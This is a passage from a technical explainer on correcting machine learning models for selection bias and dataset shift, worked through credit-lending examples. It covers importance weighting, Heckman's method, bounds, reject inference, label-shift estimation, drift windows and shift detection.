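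|R(h_w) − R(h_ŵ)| ≤ (σ²κ²B² / 2λ) √[(log 2m′ + log 1/δ) / (p₀n)]

The left side is the difference in expected loss between a model trained with perfect weights and one trained with estimated weights. On the right, n is the size of the population sample, p₀ is the share of the rarest kind of case in it, and m′ is the number of distinct kinds of case in the training data. B is the largest true or estimated value of 1/P(s=1|x). The other symbols are constants of the learning method, which penalises complicated models more when λ is larger.

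The limit shrinks as the population sample grows, but it increases with the square of B. For the lender that kept half of its thin files, B is 2. If it had kept one in 50, B would be 50 and the limit would be 625 times as high. The limit for kernel mean matching is proportional to √(B′²/m + 1/n), where B′ is the largest weight the method allows, so it rises more slowly with B′. But it also has a factor that becomes very large when some training cases are nearly identical.

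The same paper tested both methods on nine public datasets with simulated selection on the covariates. For each dataset, the researchers tried ten selection rules and kept the one for which perfect weights helped most, so the tests favoured weighting. Weights from grouped counts reduced the error on all nine datasets. Kernel mean matching reduced it on five and increased it on four. On one set of California house prices, the normalised squared error was 0.395 with no correction and 0.595 with kernel mean matching.

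### Weighting the validation records

As the previous section explained, cross-validation has the same bias as the archive. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Masashi Sugiyama, Matthias Krauledat and Klaus-Robert Müller published in 2007, multiplies the loss on each held-out record by that record's importance weight.

For the archive with half of its thin files missing, the expected Brier score is 0.24 on thin files and 0.09 on thick ones. Thin files are a third of the archive, so ordinary cross-validation gives 0.140. With weights of 1.5 and 0.75, the average is

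1.5 × (1/3) × 0.24 + 0.75 × (2/3) × 0.09 = 0.165

which is the model's true score on all applicants. The lender that lost half of its thin-file defaulters' records would get 0.139 instead of 0.133, when its true score is 0.176. Weighted validation would leave this lender almost as overconfident as before.

### The cost in precision

Weighting reduces bias but makes estimates less precise. Suppose only one thin file in 50 survived. Of 1,000 applicants, the archive would contain 500 with thick files and 10 with thin ones, and those 10 would have to represent 500 people. If one more of the 10 happened to default, the lender's estimate of the overall default rate would rise by five percentage points.

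A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For the 750 records that remain after the lender loses half of its thin files, it is 667. For the 510 records in the more extreme example, it is 39.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studies how this number depends on selection. When the weights are correct, his result implies that the effective sample size, as a share of all applicants, approaches

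1 / E[1 / P(s=1|x)]

where E is the average over the population. A few applicants with tiny chances of approval can therefore use up most of the information in a large dataset. A German bank in Bücker's study received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. After he weighted the accepted loans by their estimated chances of acceptance, the effective sample size was 342.

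The measure can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In one of Bücker's simulations, with two million cases, the effective sample size should have been about 96,000, but three random samples gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000. A few cases with very large weights account for much of the imprecision, and a sample may include none of them.

### Weighting flexible models

Weighting matters most for misspecified models, such as the straight line in the previous section. But if a large neural network can fit every training label almost perfectly, its training loss is close to zero for any set of positive weights, so the weights hardly change which solutions have a low loss. They can still affect which solution training reaches. They also matter more if developers stop training early or penalise large parameters, because fitting some cases better can then mean fitting others worse. Weighting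 the validation records doesn't have this limitation, since the network hasn't been fitted to them.

### Heckman's two steps

None of these weights help when selection depends on something that affects the outcome but isn't in the data, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant. James Heckman published a method for this case in 1979. It requires covariates for everyone, including those who weren't selected, so a lender can use it only if it kept the forms of refused applicants.

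The method is easiest to explain with a numerical outcome, so let y be the profit in dollars that a loan would make. Heckman's model has two equations:

s = 1 if a + u > 0

y = f(x) + ε, observed only if s = 1

Here a is a score calculated from the recorded variables, and u is everything else that affects approval, such as the officer's impression. f(x) is the average profit for applicants with covariates x, and ε is a particular loan's profit minus that average. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If the officer is a good judge of people, ρ is positive.

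An applicant with score a is approved only if u is greater than −a. For a standard normal variable, the average of the values above −a is

λ(a) = φ(a) / Φ(a)

where φ is the normal density and Φ(a) is the probability of approval. This ratio is called the inverse Mills ratio. Each additional unit of u comes with an average of ρσ additional dollars of ε, so among approved applicants

E[y | x, s=1] = f(x) + ρσ λ(a)

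The last term is the selection bias. If σ is $1,000 and ρ is 0.5, it has these values:

| Chance of approval, given the form | λ(a) | Average profit overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | $54 |
| 50% | 0.80 | $399 |
| 10% | 1.75 | $877 |

When the form alone makes approval almost certain, we learn little about the applicant from the approval. Someone approved despite a poor form must have impressed the officer, and such people are more profitable than we would predict from their forms.

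The lender first estimates a for each applicant by fitting a probit model that predicts approval from the recorded variables, using data on everyone who applied. It then regresses profit on the covariates and λ(a), using only the approved loans. The coefficient on λ(a) estimates ρσ. To predict the profit from a new applicant, the lender uses f(x) without the correction term.

### Why the method needs an instrument

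If the same covariates determine both a and f(x), then λ(a) is also a function of x. Only the assumed shapes of the two functions then determine how much of the pattern in the approved loans the regression attributes to f(x) and how much to the correction. A flexible f(x) could absorb the correction entirely.

The usual solution is an instrument, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose the lender assigns applicants at random to a strict or a lenient officer. For applicants with a certain kind of form, the strict officer approves 10% and the lenient one 95%. The strict officer's loans make an average profit of $1,077, and the lenient officer's make $254. Since the applicants were alike on average, the $823 difference must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ(a), about 1.65, gives ρσ = $500. Selection therefore raises the lenient officer's average by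 $54, so the true average for such applicants is $200.

This works only if the officer has no effect on repayment, which would be false if strict officers also gave borrowers better advice. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, suggests possible instruments for machine learning, including which sensor, site or annotator produced each case. An automated lender may have no such instrument, because it chooses approval criteria that predict default and has little reason to use one that doesn't.

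Howe, an independent researcher, compares weighting with versions of Heckman's method that use neural networks for f(x), in a July 2026 preprint that doesn't mention peer review. In the main experiment, the chance of selection depended on one covariate, an instrument and an unobserved factor whose correlation with the noise in the outcome was as high as 0.9. Each method produced intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes, and Howe checked these intervals where cases had at most a 30% chance of selection.

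At a correlation of 0.9, the uncorrected networks' intervals contained 64.4% of the outcomes in those regions. Weighting lowered this to 43.1%, even though Howe used the exact selection probabilities given the observed variables. He attributes this drop to the extra weight given to cases that were selected despite a low probability, which have the most unusual unobserved factors. With Heckman's two-step method, the intervals contained 88.9% of the outcomes.

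Without the instrument, the two-step method's intervals contained only 40.3% of outcomes. A version that fits both equations at once still reached 84.7%, but only because its intervals were so wide, and its average prediction was badly wrong. A lender that checked only the intervals' coverage would not have noticed the failure.

The experiment strongly favours Heckman's method, because Howe generated the data from the model that the method assumes. He also tested real data on house prices and wine, where the two-step method had the lowest calibration error in the under-sampled regions of any method without access to the missing data. But he simulated the selection and the instrument there too. The results support the argument that weighting can't correct for unobserved factors, but they are weaker evidence that Heckman's method would work on data from a real lender.

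Bücker examines a different kind of variable, the shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but doesn't affect selection once the outcome and the other covariates are known. It can also, in principle, identify the missing information. In a 2013 study of the German bank's data, Bücker and his co-authors used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as a shadow variable, because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance. He now finds that it barely predicts default. None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both requirements, which he attributes to the bank using the same characteristics to predict default and to decide whom to accept.

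### Cases that had no chance of selection

Weighting can't help the lender in the second section, which refused everyone with a thin file and so has no thin-file loans to weight. Heckman's method can still produce a prediction for applicants with thin files, but only by extending a pattern found in thick files to them.

Such gaps can be large. Bücker also analysed 2014 data from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. It funded about 223,000 of 1.84 million applications. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores. More than a million applications therefore have no funded loan with a comparable score in the data.

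### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When the data can't determine the default rate, a lender can calculate the range of rates that fit its data. The loan officer in the second section refused a fifth of thin-file applicants, and those refused were a tenth of all applicants. Among approved applicants, 25% of those with thin files and 10% of those with thick files defaulted. If everyone the officer refused would have repaid, the overall default rate is 15%, and if they would all have defaulted, it is 25%. These worst-case ranges are often named after the economist Charles Manski.

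These bounds require no assumptions about how the loan officer chose applicants, but they can be too wide to be useful. A lender that refused all applicants with little credit history would know only that the default rate was between 5% and 55%.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, narrows the range by limiting how much the odds of default can differ between approved and refused applicants with the same covariates. If p is the default rate among those approved and Γ is the largest allowed ratio between the odds, the rate among those refused lies between

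p / [p + Γ(1 − p)] and Γp / [1 − p + Γp]

For the officer's thin-file applicants, p is 25%:

| Largest allowed odds ratio (Γ) | Default rate among refused applicants | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 14% to 40% | 16.4% to 19.0% |
| 5 | 6% to 63% | 15.6% to 21.3% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 15% to 25% |

The first row applies if refused applicants were no riskier than approved ones with the same file, and it gives the same 17.5% as importance weighting. The officer in the example refused only people who would have defaulted, so the true rate is 25%. No finite value of Γ gives a range that includes 25%, because the odds of default among the refused applicants are infinite.

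The choice of Γ therefore matters a great deal, and the records can't determine it. Liu and colleagues object that people using such methods choose these limits ad hoc, and that the resulting bounds are often too loose. Their own upper limit, described in the previous section, avoids this choice.

The range can also help a lender decide which missing outcomes to look for. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain their outcome is and how much it would change the model's loss, relative to the cost of finding out. He tested this by hiding some known loan outcomes and estimating the model's average loss on its worst predictions. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when he chose cases at random.

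### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Credit scorers more often fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, which is called reject inference. The simplest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants and uses its predictions to label the rejected ones. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns defaults within each band at a rate the lender chooses, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants in that band.

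In the loan officer example, the model would give the refused applicants a 25% risk of default. Filling in their outcomes at that rate would leave the lender's estimate unchanged at 17.5%. Parcelling would give the right answer if the lender assumed that all the refused applicants would have defaulted, but the improvement would come entirely from that assumption.

A proper test of a correction needs loans to people whom the lender would normally reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The training data contained 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% defaulted (became at least three months overdue), compared with 39% of the ordinary accepted loans.

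The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the randomly approved loans. The last column shows the average default rate if the lender used the model to accept the safest 20% to 40% of applicants:

| Method | AUC | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
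| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Importance weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The bivariate probit, a version of Heckman's method for yes-or-no outcomes, did much worse than ignoring rejected applicants, and most other established methods made little difference. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that Heckman's method did poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so selection probably depended mainly on recorded features. In their simulations, the method became the best option only when staff overruled more than about a fifth of the model's decisions.

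The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, labels only the rejected applicants about whom a simple model is most confident, adds more defaulters than repayers, and stops when the results no longer improve. It reduced the default rate among accepted applicants by 1.8 percentage points, a useful gain for a lender, but this result comes from one company and a single set of 1,967 test loans. Bücker mentions a more worrying result by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy while the share of positive cases that the model catches collapses.

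Kozodoi and colleagues found that selection bias harmed evaluation more than training. When they estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, the typical error was 0.123. Importance-weighted validation had an error of 0.128, although it was slightly better at predicting the default rate among accepted applicants.

The alternative includes the rejected applicants in the evaluation. It assigns them random outcomes based on risk scores from an existing model, calculates the AUC, repeats this many times, and averages the results. The typical error fell to 0.011. Although the scores came from a biased model, including rejected applicants with imperfect labels was still better than leaving them out.

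The researchers also estimated what each improvement would be worth to a lender, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due when a borrower defaults. Better training added about $3 of profit per loan. Better evaluation added about $29, because it helped the lender choose what share of applicants to accept.

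## Correcting for a changed environment

After the environment changes, a lender's records may be complete and accurate but describe conditions that no longer hold. The right correction depends on what changed. If it was only the mix of covariates, importance weighting works as it does for selection on x. Other changes need other remedies:

| What changed | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
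| The class shares | Adjust the model's probabilities | Unlabelled new cases, and an unchanged P(x\|y) |
| Everything, a little at a time | Train on recent records | A steady supply of new labels |
| A measuring instrument | Convert its readings to the old scale | Cases measured both ways |
| Some relations between covariates and label | Rely on the others | Knowledge of which relations are stable |
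| P(y\|x) in an unknown way | Learn the relation again | New labels |

### Adjusting for new class shares

Prior probability shift distorts a model's probabilities in a way that can be calculated. By Bayes' rule,

P_tr(y|x) = P(x|y) P_tr(y) / P_tr(x)

P_te(y|x) = P(x|y) P_te(y) / P_te(x)

P(x|y) is the same in both populations, so dividing the second equation by the first removes it:

P_te(y|x) = P_tr(y|x) × [P_te(y) / P_tr(y)] × [P_tr(x) / P_te(x)]

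The last factor is the same for every label. It is therefore enough to multiply each label's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P_te(y|x) ∝ P_tr(y|x) P_te(y) / P_tr(y)

Suppose the lender's default rate rises from 25% to 50%. Its model gives a thin file a 0.40 probability of default and a 0.60 probability of repayment. Multiplying these by 0.50/0.25 and 0.50/0.75 gives 0.80 and 0.40, and rescaling those to sum to 1 gives 67% and 33%. The same steps raise the default risk for thick files from 10% to 25%. The corrected risks of 67% and 25% match the true rates in the first section's example of prior probability shift.

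*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) addresses models whose training data had the wrong class shares from the start. This happens in case-control studies, where researchers decide how many people with and without a disease to recruit. The adjustment requires the new class shares, but no retraining and no model of P(x|y), which would be very hard to estimate for data such as X-ray images.

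### Estimating the shares from a model's errors

Counting the model's predictions gives only a rough estimate of the new shares, because the count includes the model's mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. Lipton and colleagues suspect the true rate is even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in uncertain cases.

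The model's error rates on the old data can settle this. Suppose it flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without. Under prior probability shift, these rates stay the same, because X-rays of each group look as they did before. If d is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then

0.60 d + 0.0004 (1 − d) = 0.05

which gives d ≈ 8.3%.

A table of how often a model makes each prediction for each true label is called its confusion matrix. With more than two classes, there is one equation for each predicted label, and solving them together means inverting the matrix. Tasche credits the method to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. Lipton and colleagues learned of its history in epidemiology only after submitting their paper. They prove that the estimates converge to the true shares under three conditions:

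- P(x|y) is the same in both populations;
- every class in the target population also appears in the training data;
- the confusion matrix can be inverted.

With two classes, the last condition means that the model must flag positives and negatives at different rates. It doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. But a weak model makes the estimate less precise, because sampling error in the share of flagged cases is divided by the difference between the two rates. The lender's rule of flagging thin files catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 40% of repayers, so sampling error becomes 2.5 times as large. With 1,000 new applicants, the estimated default rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

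The method fails for a lender that predicts repayment for everyone, since defaulters and repayers then get the same prediction. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses the model's probabilities instead. In the old data, the lender's average predicted risk was 34% for defaulters and 22% for repayers. Among the new applicants, it is 28%, halfway between the two, so the estimated default rate is 50%.

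### Estimating the shares by expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from the training shares and repeats two steps:

1. Use the adjustment formula to fit each new case's probabilities to the current estimate of the class shares.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities over all new cases to get the next estimate.

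Suppose 60% of the lender's new applicants have thin files. The first round makes no adjustment because the estimate is still the training share. The average is therefore 28%, the same as the covariate shift estimate in the fifth section. The next two rounds give 31% and 33%. After 23 rounds, the estimate is within half a percentage point of 50%, the default rate that makes the new mix of files most likely.

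*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that EM treats the model's probabilities as true. If the lender's model wrongly gave thin files a 50% risk instead of 40%, EM would estimate that 70% of the new applicants will default. The confusion matrix method would still give 50%, because it compares the model's outputs with known outcomes. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM converges to the true shares only if the model is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate, though later papers rarely mention the accuracy condition.

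Developers can recalibrate a model on held-out training data before they use EM. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, a common way to do this, left a systematic bias, so that the average predictions differed from the true class shares even without any shift. Once that bias was corrected, EM gave better classifiers than retraining on weighted data, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) recounts.

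### When more than the class shares has changed

González and colleagues tested these estimators on Amazon product reviews. In one experiment, the share of positive reviews differed by 50 percentage points between training and test data. In another, the share was 50% in both, but the models learned only from reviews of electronics and were tested only on reviews of books. The average errors, in percentage points, were roughly:

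| Method | Only the class shares change | Only the product changes |
|---|---|---|
| Count the predicted labels | 17 | 11 |
| Average the predicted probabilities | 16 | 7 |
| Confusion matrix, using labels | 9 | 15 |
| Confusion matrix, using probabilities | 4 | 11 |
| EM | 3 | 20 |

EM assumes that only the class shares change. It was the best method when that was true and the worst when it wasn't. Between electronics and books, it counted the difference in vocabulary as a change in the share of positive reviews.

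This was the most extreme change of product in the experiment. When the mix of products changed by half as much and the share of positive reviews also rose from 50% to 75%, EM was wrong by 2 to 3 percentage points and the unadjusted average by about 11. So a moderate change in the covariates is a weak reason for a lender to skip the adjustment if it expects the class shares to change.

In 46 of the 100 cases where the confusion matrix method did worst with predicted labels, the two rates it compares were almost equal, differing by less than 0.05. The largest errors came when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one class, which was too few to estimate that class's error rate reliably.

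Adjustment can also do harm when only one hidden subgroup grows. González and colleagues varied the number of positive reviews in one product category and kept the other groups unchanged. The model recognised positive reviews in that category more easily than those in other categories, so its error rates changed, and every method that relied on the old rates did worse. Unadjusted counts did better than under ordinary prior probability shift, but only because two errors partly cancelled each other.

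Some methods relax the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets class shares change by different amounts depending on chosen covariates, and estimates the changes by EM. A lender could use this if a factory closure had raised defaults in one town. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that only their shares change. These methods still require something to stay fixed, such as the distribution of features within each subclass.

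### How many old records to keep

If the environment is always changing slightly, every record is a little out of date, and the lender has to decide how many to keep. Suppose it estimates a default rate from its last n loans. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a larger n also means using older loans. If the true rate drifts by Δ with each new loan, the oldest loan is out of date by about Δn. A simple measure of the total error is

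c/√n + Δn

where c depends on how variable the outcomes are. The derivative is −c/(2n^(3/2)) + Δ, and setting it to zero gives

n = (c/2Δ)^(2/3)

If c = 1 and the default rate drifts by one percentage point every 100 loans, then Δ = 0.0001 and the best window is about 292 loans. That window has a total error of 0.088, compared with 0.110 for a window of 100 loans and 0.132 for one of 1,000. Because of the exponent, drift that is eight times slower makes the best window only four times longer.

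This calculation treats every loan as if it were as old as the oldest one. Using the average age instead halves the second term and gives a window of about 464 loans. The formula is more useful for showing how the best window depends on the speed of change than for choosing an exact number.

A lender rarely knows Δ, which may itself change. Adaptive methods therefore set the window's length from the data. ADWIN, an algorithm that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adds each new outcome to the window, then splits the window at many points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. With a strict threshold, ADWIN raises fewer false alarms but keeps outdated records longer.

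Older records are sometimes more relevant than recent ones. If students apply for loans every summer, last summer's loans are probably the best guide to next summer's, but a lender that keeps only six months of records will have discarded them.

### Detecting a change and judging its effect

Lenders often learn about outcomes too late to use them as a warning. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) studies tests that compare old and new inputs without labels. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which consist of thousands of numbers, so the researchers condensed each image to a few numbers before comparing the two sets. On two standard image datasets with simulated shifts, the best approach overall was to compare the outputs of a classifier already trained on the old data. It worked well even for many shifts that changed more than the proportions of the classes.

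A detected change may be harmless. Suppose the share of thin files rises from 50% to 52%, and the lender compares 10,000 old applicants with 10,000 new ones. The difference is almost three times its standard error, so a standard test would detect the change. If this is covariate shift, the lender's default rates are still correct. The same test would miss the first section's concept shift, which makes both rates wrong.

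Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful using only a few labels. They train a second classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, pick the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and ask someone to label them. If the original model is often wrong about these cases, the shift may be harmful. This focuses the labelling on unfamiliar cases, where the original model is more likely to fail, but the model's accuracy on those cases is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy.

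*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) uses labels from both populations to test separately for changes in P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). The results can help a lender choose between adjusting its model and retraining it, though they don't identify what caused the shift.

Leest and colleagues propose finding the cause of an alert by tracing it through a causal map of the whole system. Engineers first find the part of the software where the change appeared, then look for a fault inside it, and turn to outside events if no fault explains the change. If customers' behaviour has changed for good, the engineers should retrain the model. If the cause was a service outage that has ended, retraining on data from the outage would teach the model a pattern that no longer exists.

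Butler and colleagues note that retraining takes computing power, memory and time, and that privacy law may prevent it because a retrained model could memorise personal information. A fixed model avoids these problems, so it is a reasonable choice if the expected shifts are small.

### Recalibrating a changed instrument

Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis case in which a second hospital uses different monitors. The case shows why weighting can't correct a change in measurement. Suppose the new monitors read 0.5°C too high, so a patient at 38.0°C is recorded at 38.5°C. The model has learned how common sepsis is among patients who really are at 38.5°C. Weighting can make those training patients count for more or less, but it doesn't change the share of them who had sepsis, and that share is wrong for the new patient.

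Recalibrating the instrument means converting its readings to the old scale, here by subtracting 0.5°C. The hospital can find the conversion by measuring some patients on both kinds of monitor. It doesn't need to know which of them develop sepsis, so it can make the correction before using the model on anyone.

Without such paired readings, the hospital might adjust the new readings until their average matches the old one. This assumes that patients at the two hospitals have the same average temperature. If the new patients have higher temperatures because they are sicker, the adjustment would remove a difference that the model needs.

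Sometimes analysts know the form of the error in advance. Butler and colleagues give the example of electroencephalography, which records electrical activity in the brain. The reference voltage drifts over time and adds a similar error to all the signals from one region, so analysts can remove much of the error by subtracting the signals' average.

Recalibration is impossible if the new measurement has lost information. When the credit bureau in the third section raised the number of accounts required for a thick file, some files moved from thick to thin. A lender that receives the number of accounts can still apply the old minimum, but one that receives only the label "thin" can't tell which files moved.

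### Relying on stable relations

Another approach is to leave out covariates whose relation to the label is likely to change. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient's dementia will be severe in two years. Its inputs could include a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, a prescription is strong evidence that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. Leaving out the prescription avoids this error.

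The same problem arises in images. Dermatologists often draw marks around suspicious patches of skin before photographing them, and a model may learn to treat the marks as evidence of cancer. Developers can edit the marks out of the training images. If they have images from several hospitals with different practices, they can also train the model to ignore features that vary with the hospital. This training protects the model only against the kinds of variation found among those hospitals.

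Leaving out an unstable covariate makes the model less accurate wherever the old relation still holds. Suppose the lender stops using files and predicts a 25% risk for everyone, because it expects the overall default rate to be more stable than the rate for each type of file. Its Brier scores would be:

| | Old population | After the concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the file (predicts 40% and 10%) | 0.165 | 0.195 |
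| Ignores the file (predicts 25%) | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Ignoring the file makes the lender's result 0.0225 worse if nothing changes and 0.0075 better if the concept shift occurs. If these are the only two possibilities, the lender should ignore the file only if it thinks the shift is more than 75% likely. A larger shift would justify ignoring it at a lower probability. Butler and colleagues similarly warn that unstable relations aren't necessarily useless. They recommend stable relations as a baseline, which guarantees a minimum level of performance only if those relations are stable.

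*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to keep the unstable information and adapt to its changes. The method treats each combination of a label and an unstable attribute as a separate class. For skin images, there would be four: cancer with marks, cancer without marks, harmless with marks and harmless without. EM then estimates the new shares of these classes from unlabelled images. This assumes that images within each class look the same as before, and the estimation becomes harder as the number of combinations grows.

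### What new labels add

Unlabelled data can't reveal an arbitrary change in P(y|x), as the cats and dogs example in the first section showed. If an estimator seems accurate after such a change, that may be due to chance. González and colleagues simulated concept shift by changing how many stars made a review positive. In one test, averaging the predicted probabilities normally underestimated the share of positive reviews by about 15 percentage points. When three-star reviews stopped counting as positive, the model still classified them as positive, which offset part of the underestimate and made the method look more accurate.

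Even a few new labels can help. In the first section's example of concept shift, the default rate for thin files falls from 40% to 30%, so the old estimate is wrong by ten percentage points. A new estimate from n loans has an expected squared error of 0.30 × 0.70/n, compared with 0.10² for the old one. The two errors are equal at n = 21, and with more loans the new estimate is better on average. At n = 21, averaging the two estimates would halve the expected squared error. With 100 new loans, the standard error is less than five percentage points.

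A model with hundreds of covariates would need far more labels to relearn every relation. Its owner could instead use a small sample to update only a few parameters, such as one that raises or lowers every predicted risk. That would correct a general rise in defaults, but not this concept shift, in which one group becomes safer and the other riskier.

New labels can also be a biased sample. A borrower who defaults can do so in the third month of a loan, but one who repays usually finishes only at the end. If a lender adds each outcome to its training data as soon as the outcome is known, the newest records will contain too many defaults. The lender can avoid this by waiting until all the loans from a given month have had time to finish, but its data will then be older.

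### Remedies for the wrong cause

Correcting for the wrong type of shift can do as much damage as not correcting at all. When the share of thin files rises to 60%, the lender should keep its predictions under covariate shift but adjust them under prior probability shift. Either mistake will make its Brier score 0.052 worse than the right choice would.

Mistaking selection for a change in the environment can lead to discarding useful data. Suppose the lender starts refusing everyone with a thin file. The default rate among its borrowers falls from 25% to 10%, so an adaptive window drops the older records. Those were the only records of how thin-file borrowers repay, and the lender would need them if it wanted to lend to such people again.

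Retraining can also preserve an old bias. The loan officer in the second section refused half of the thin-file applicants who would have defaulted, so the records showed a default rate of 25% instead of the true 40%. Suppose a recession then raises the true rate to 60%, and the officer still spots half of the future defaulters. Of every 100 thin-file applicants, the officer refuses 30, and 30 of the 70 who get loans default, so the new records show a default rate of about 43%.

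A model retrained on these recent loans would predict a default rate of 43%, up from 25%. But it would understate the risk for thin-file applicants as a whole by 17 percentage points, compared with 15 before the recession. The lender might take the higher estimate as a sign that the model had fully adjusted to the recession. Retraining the model more often wouldn't help, because the officer would have filtered the newer loans in the same way.
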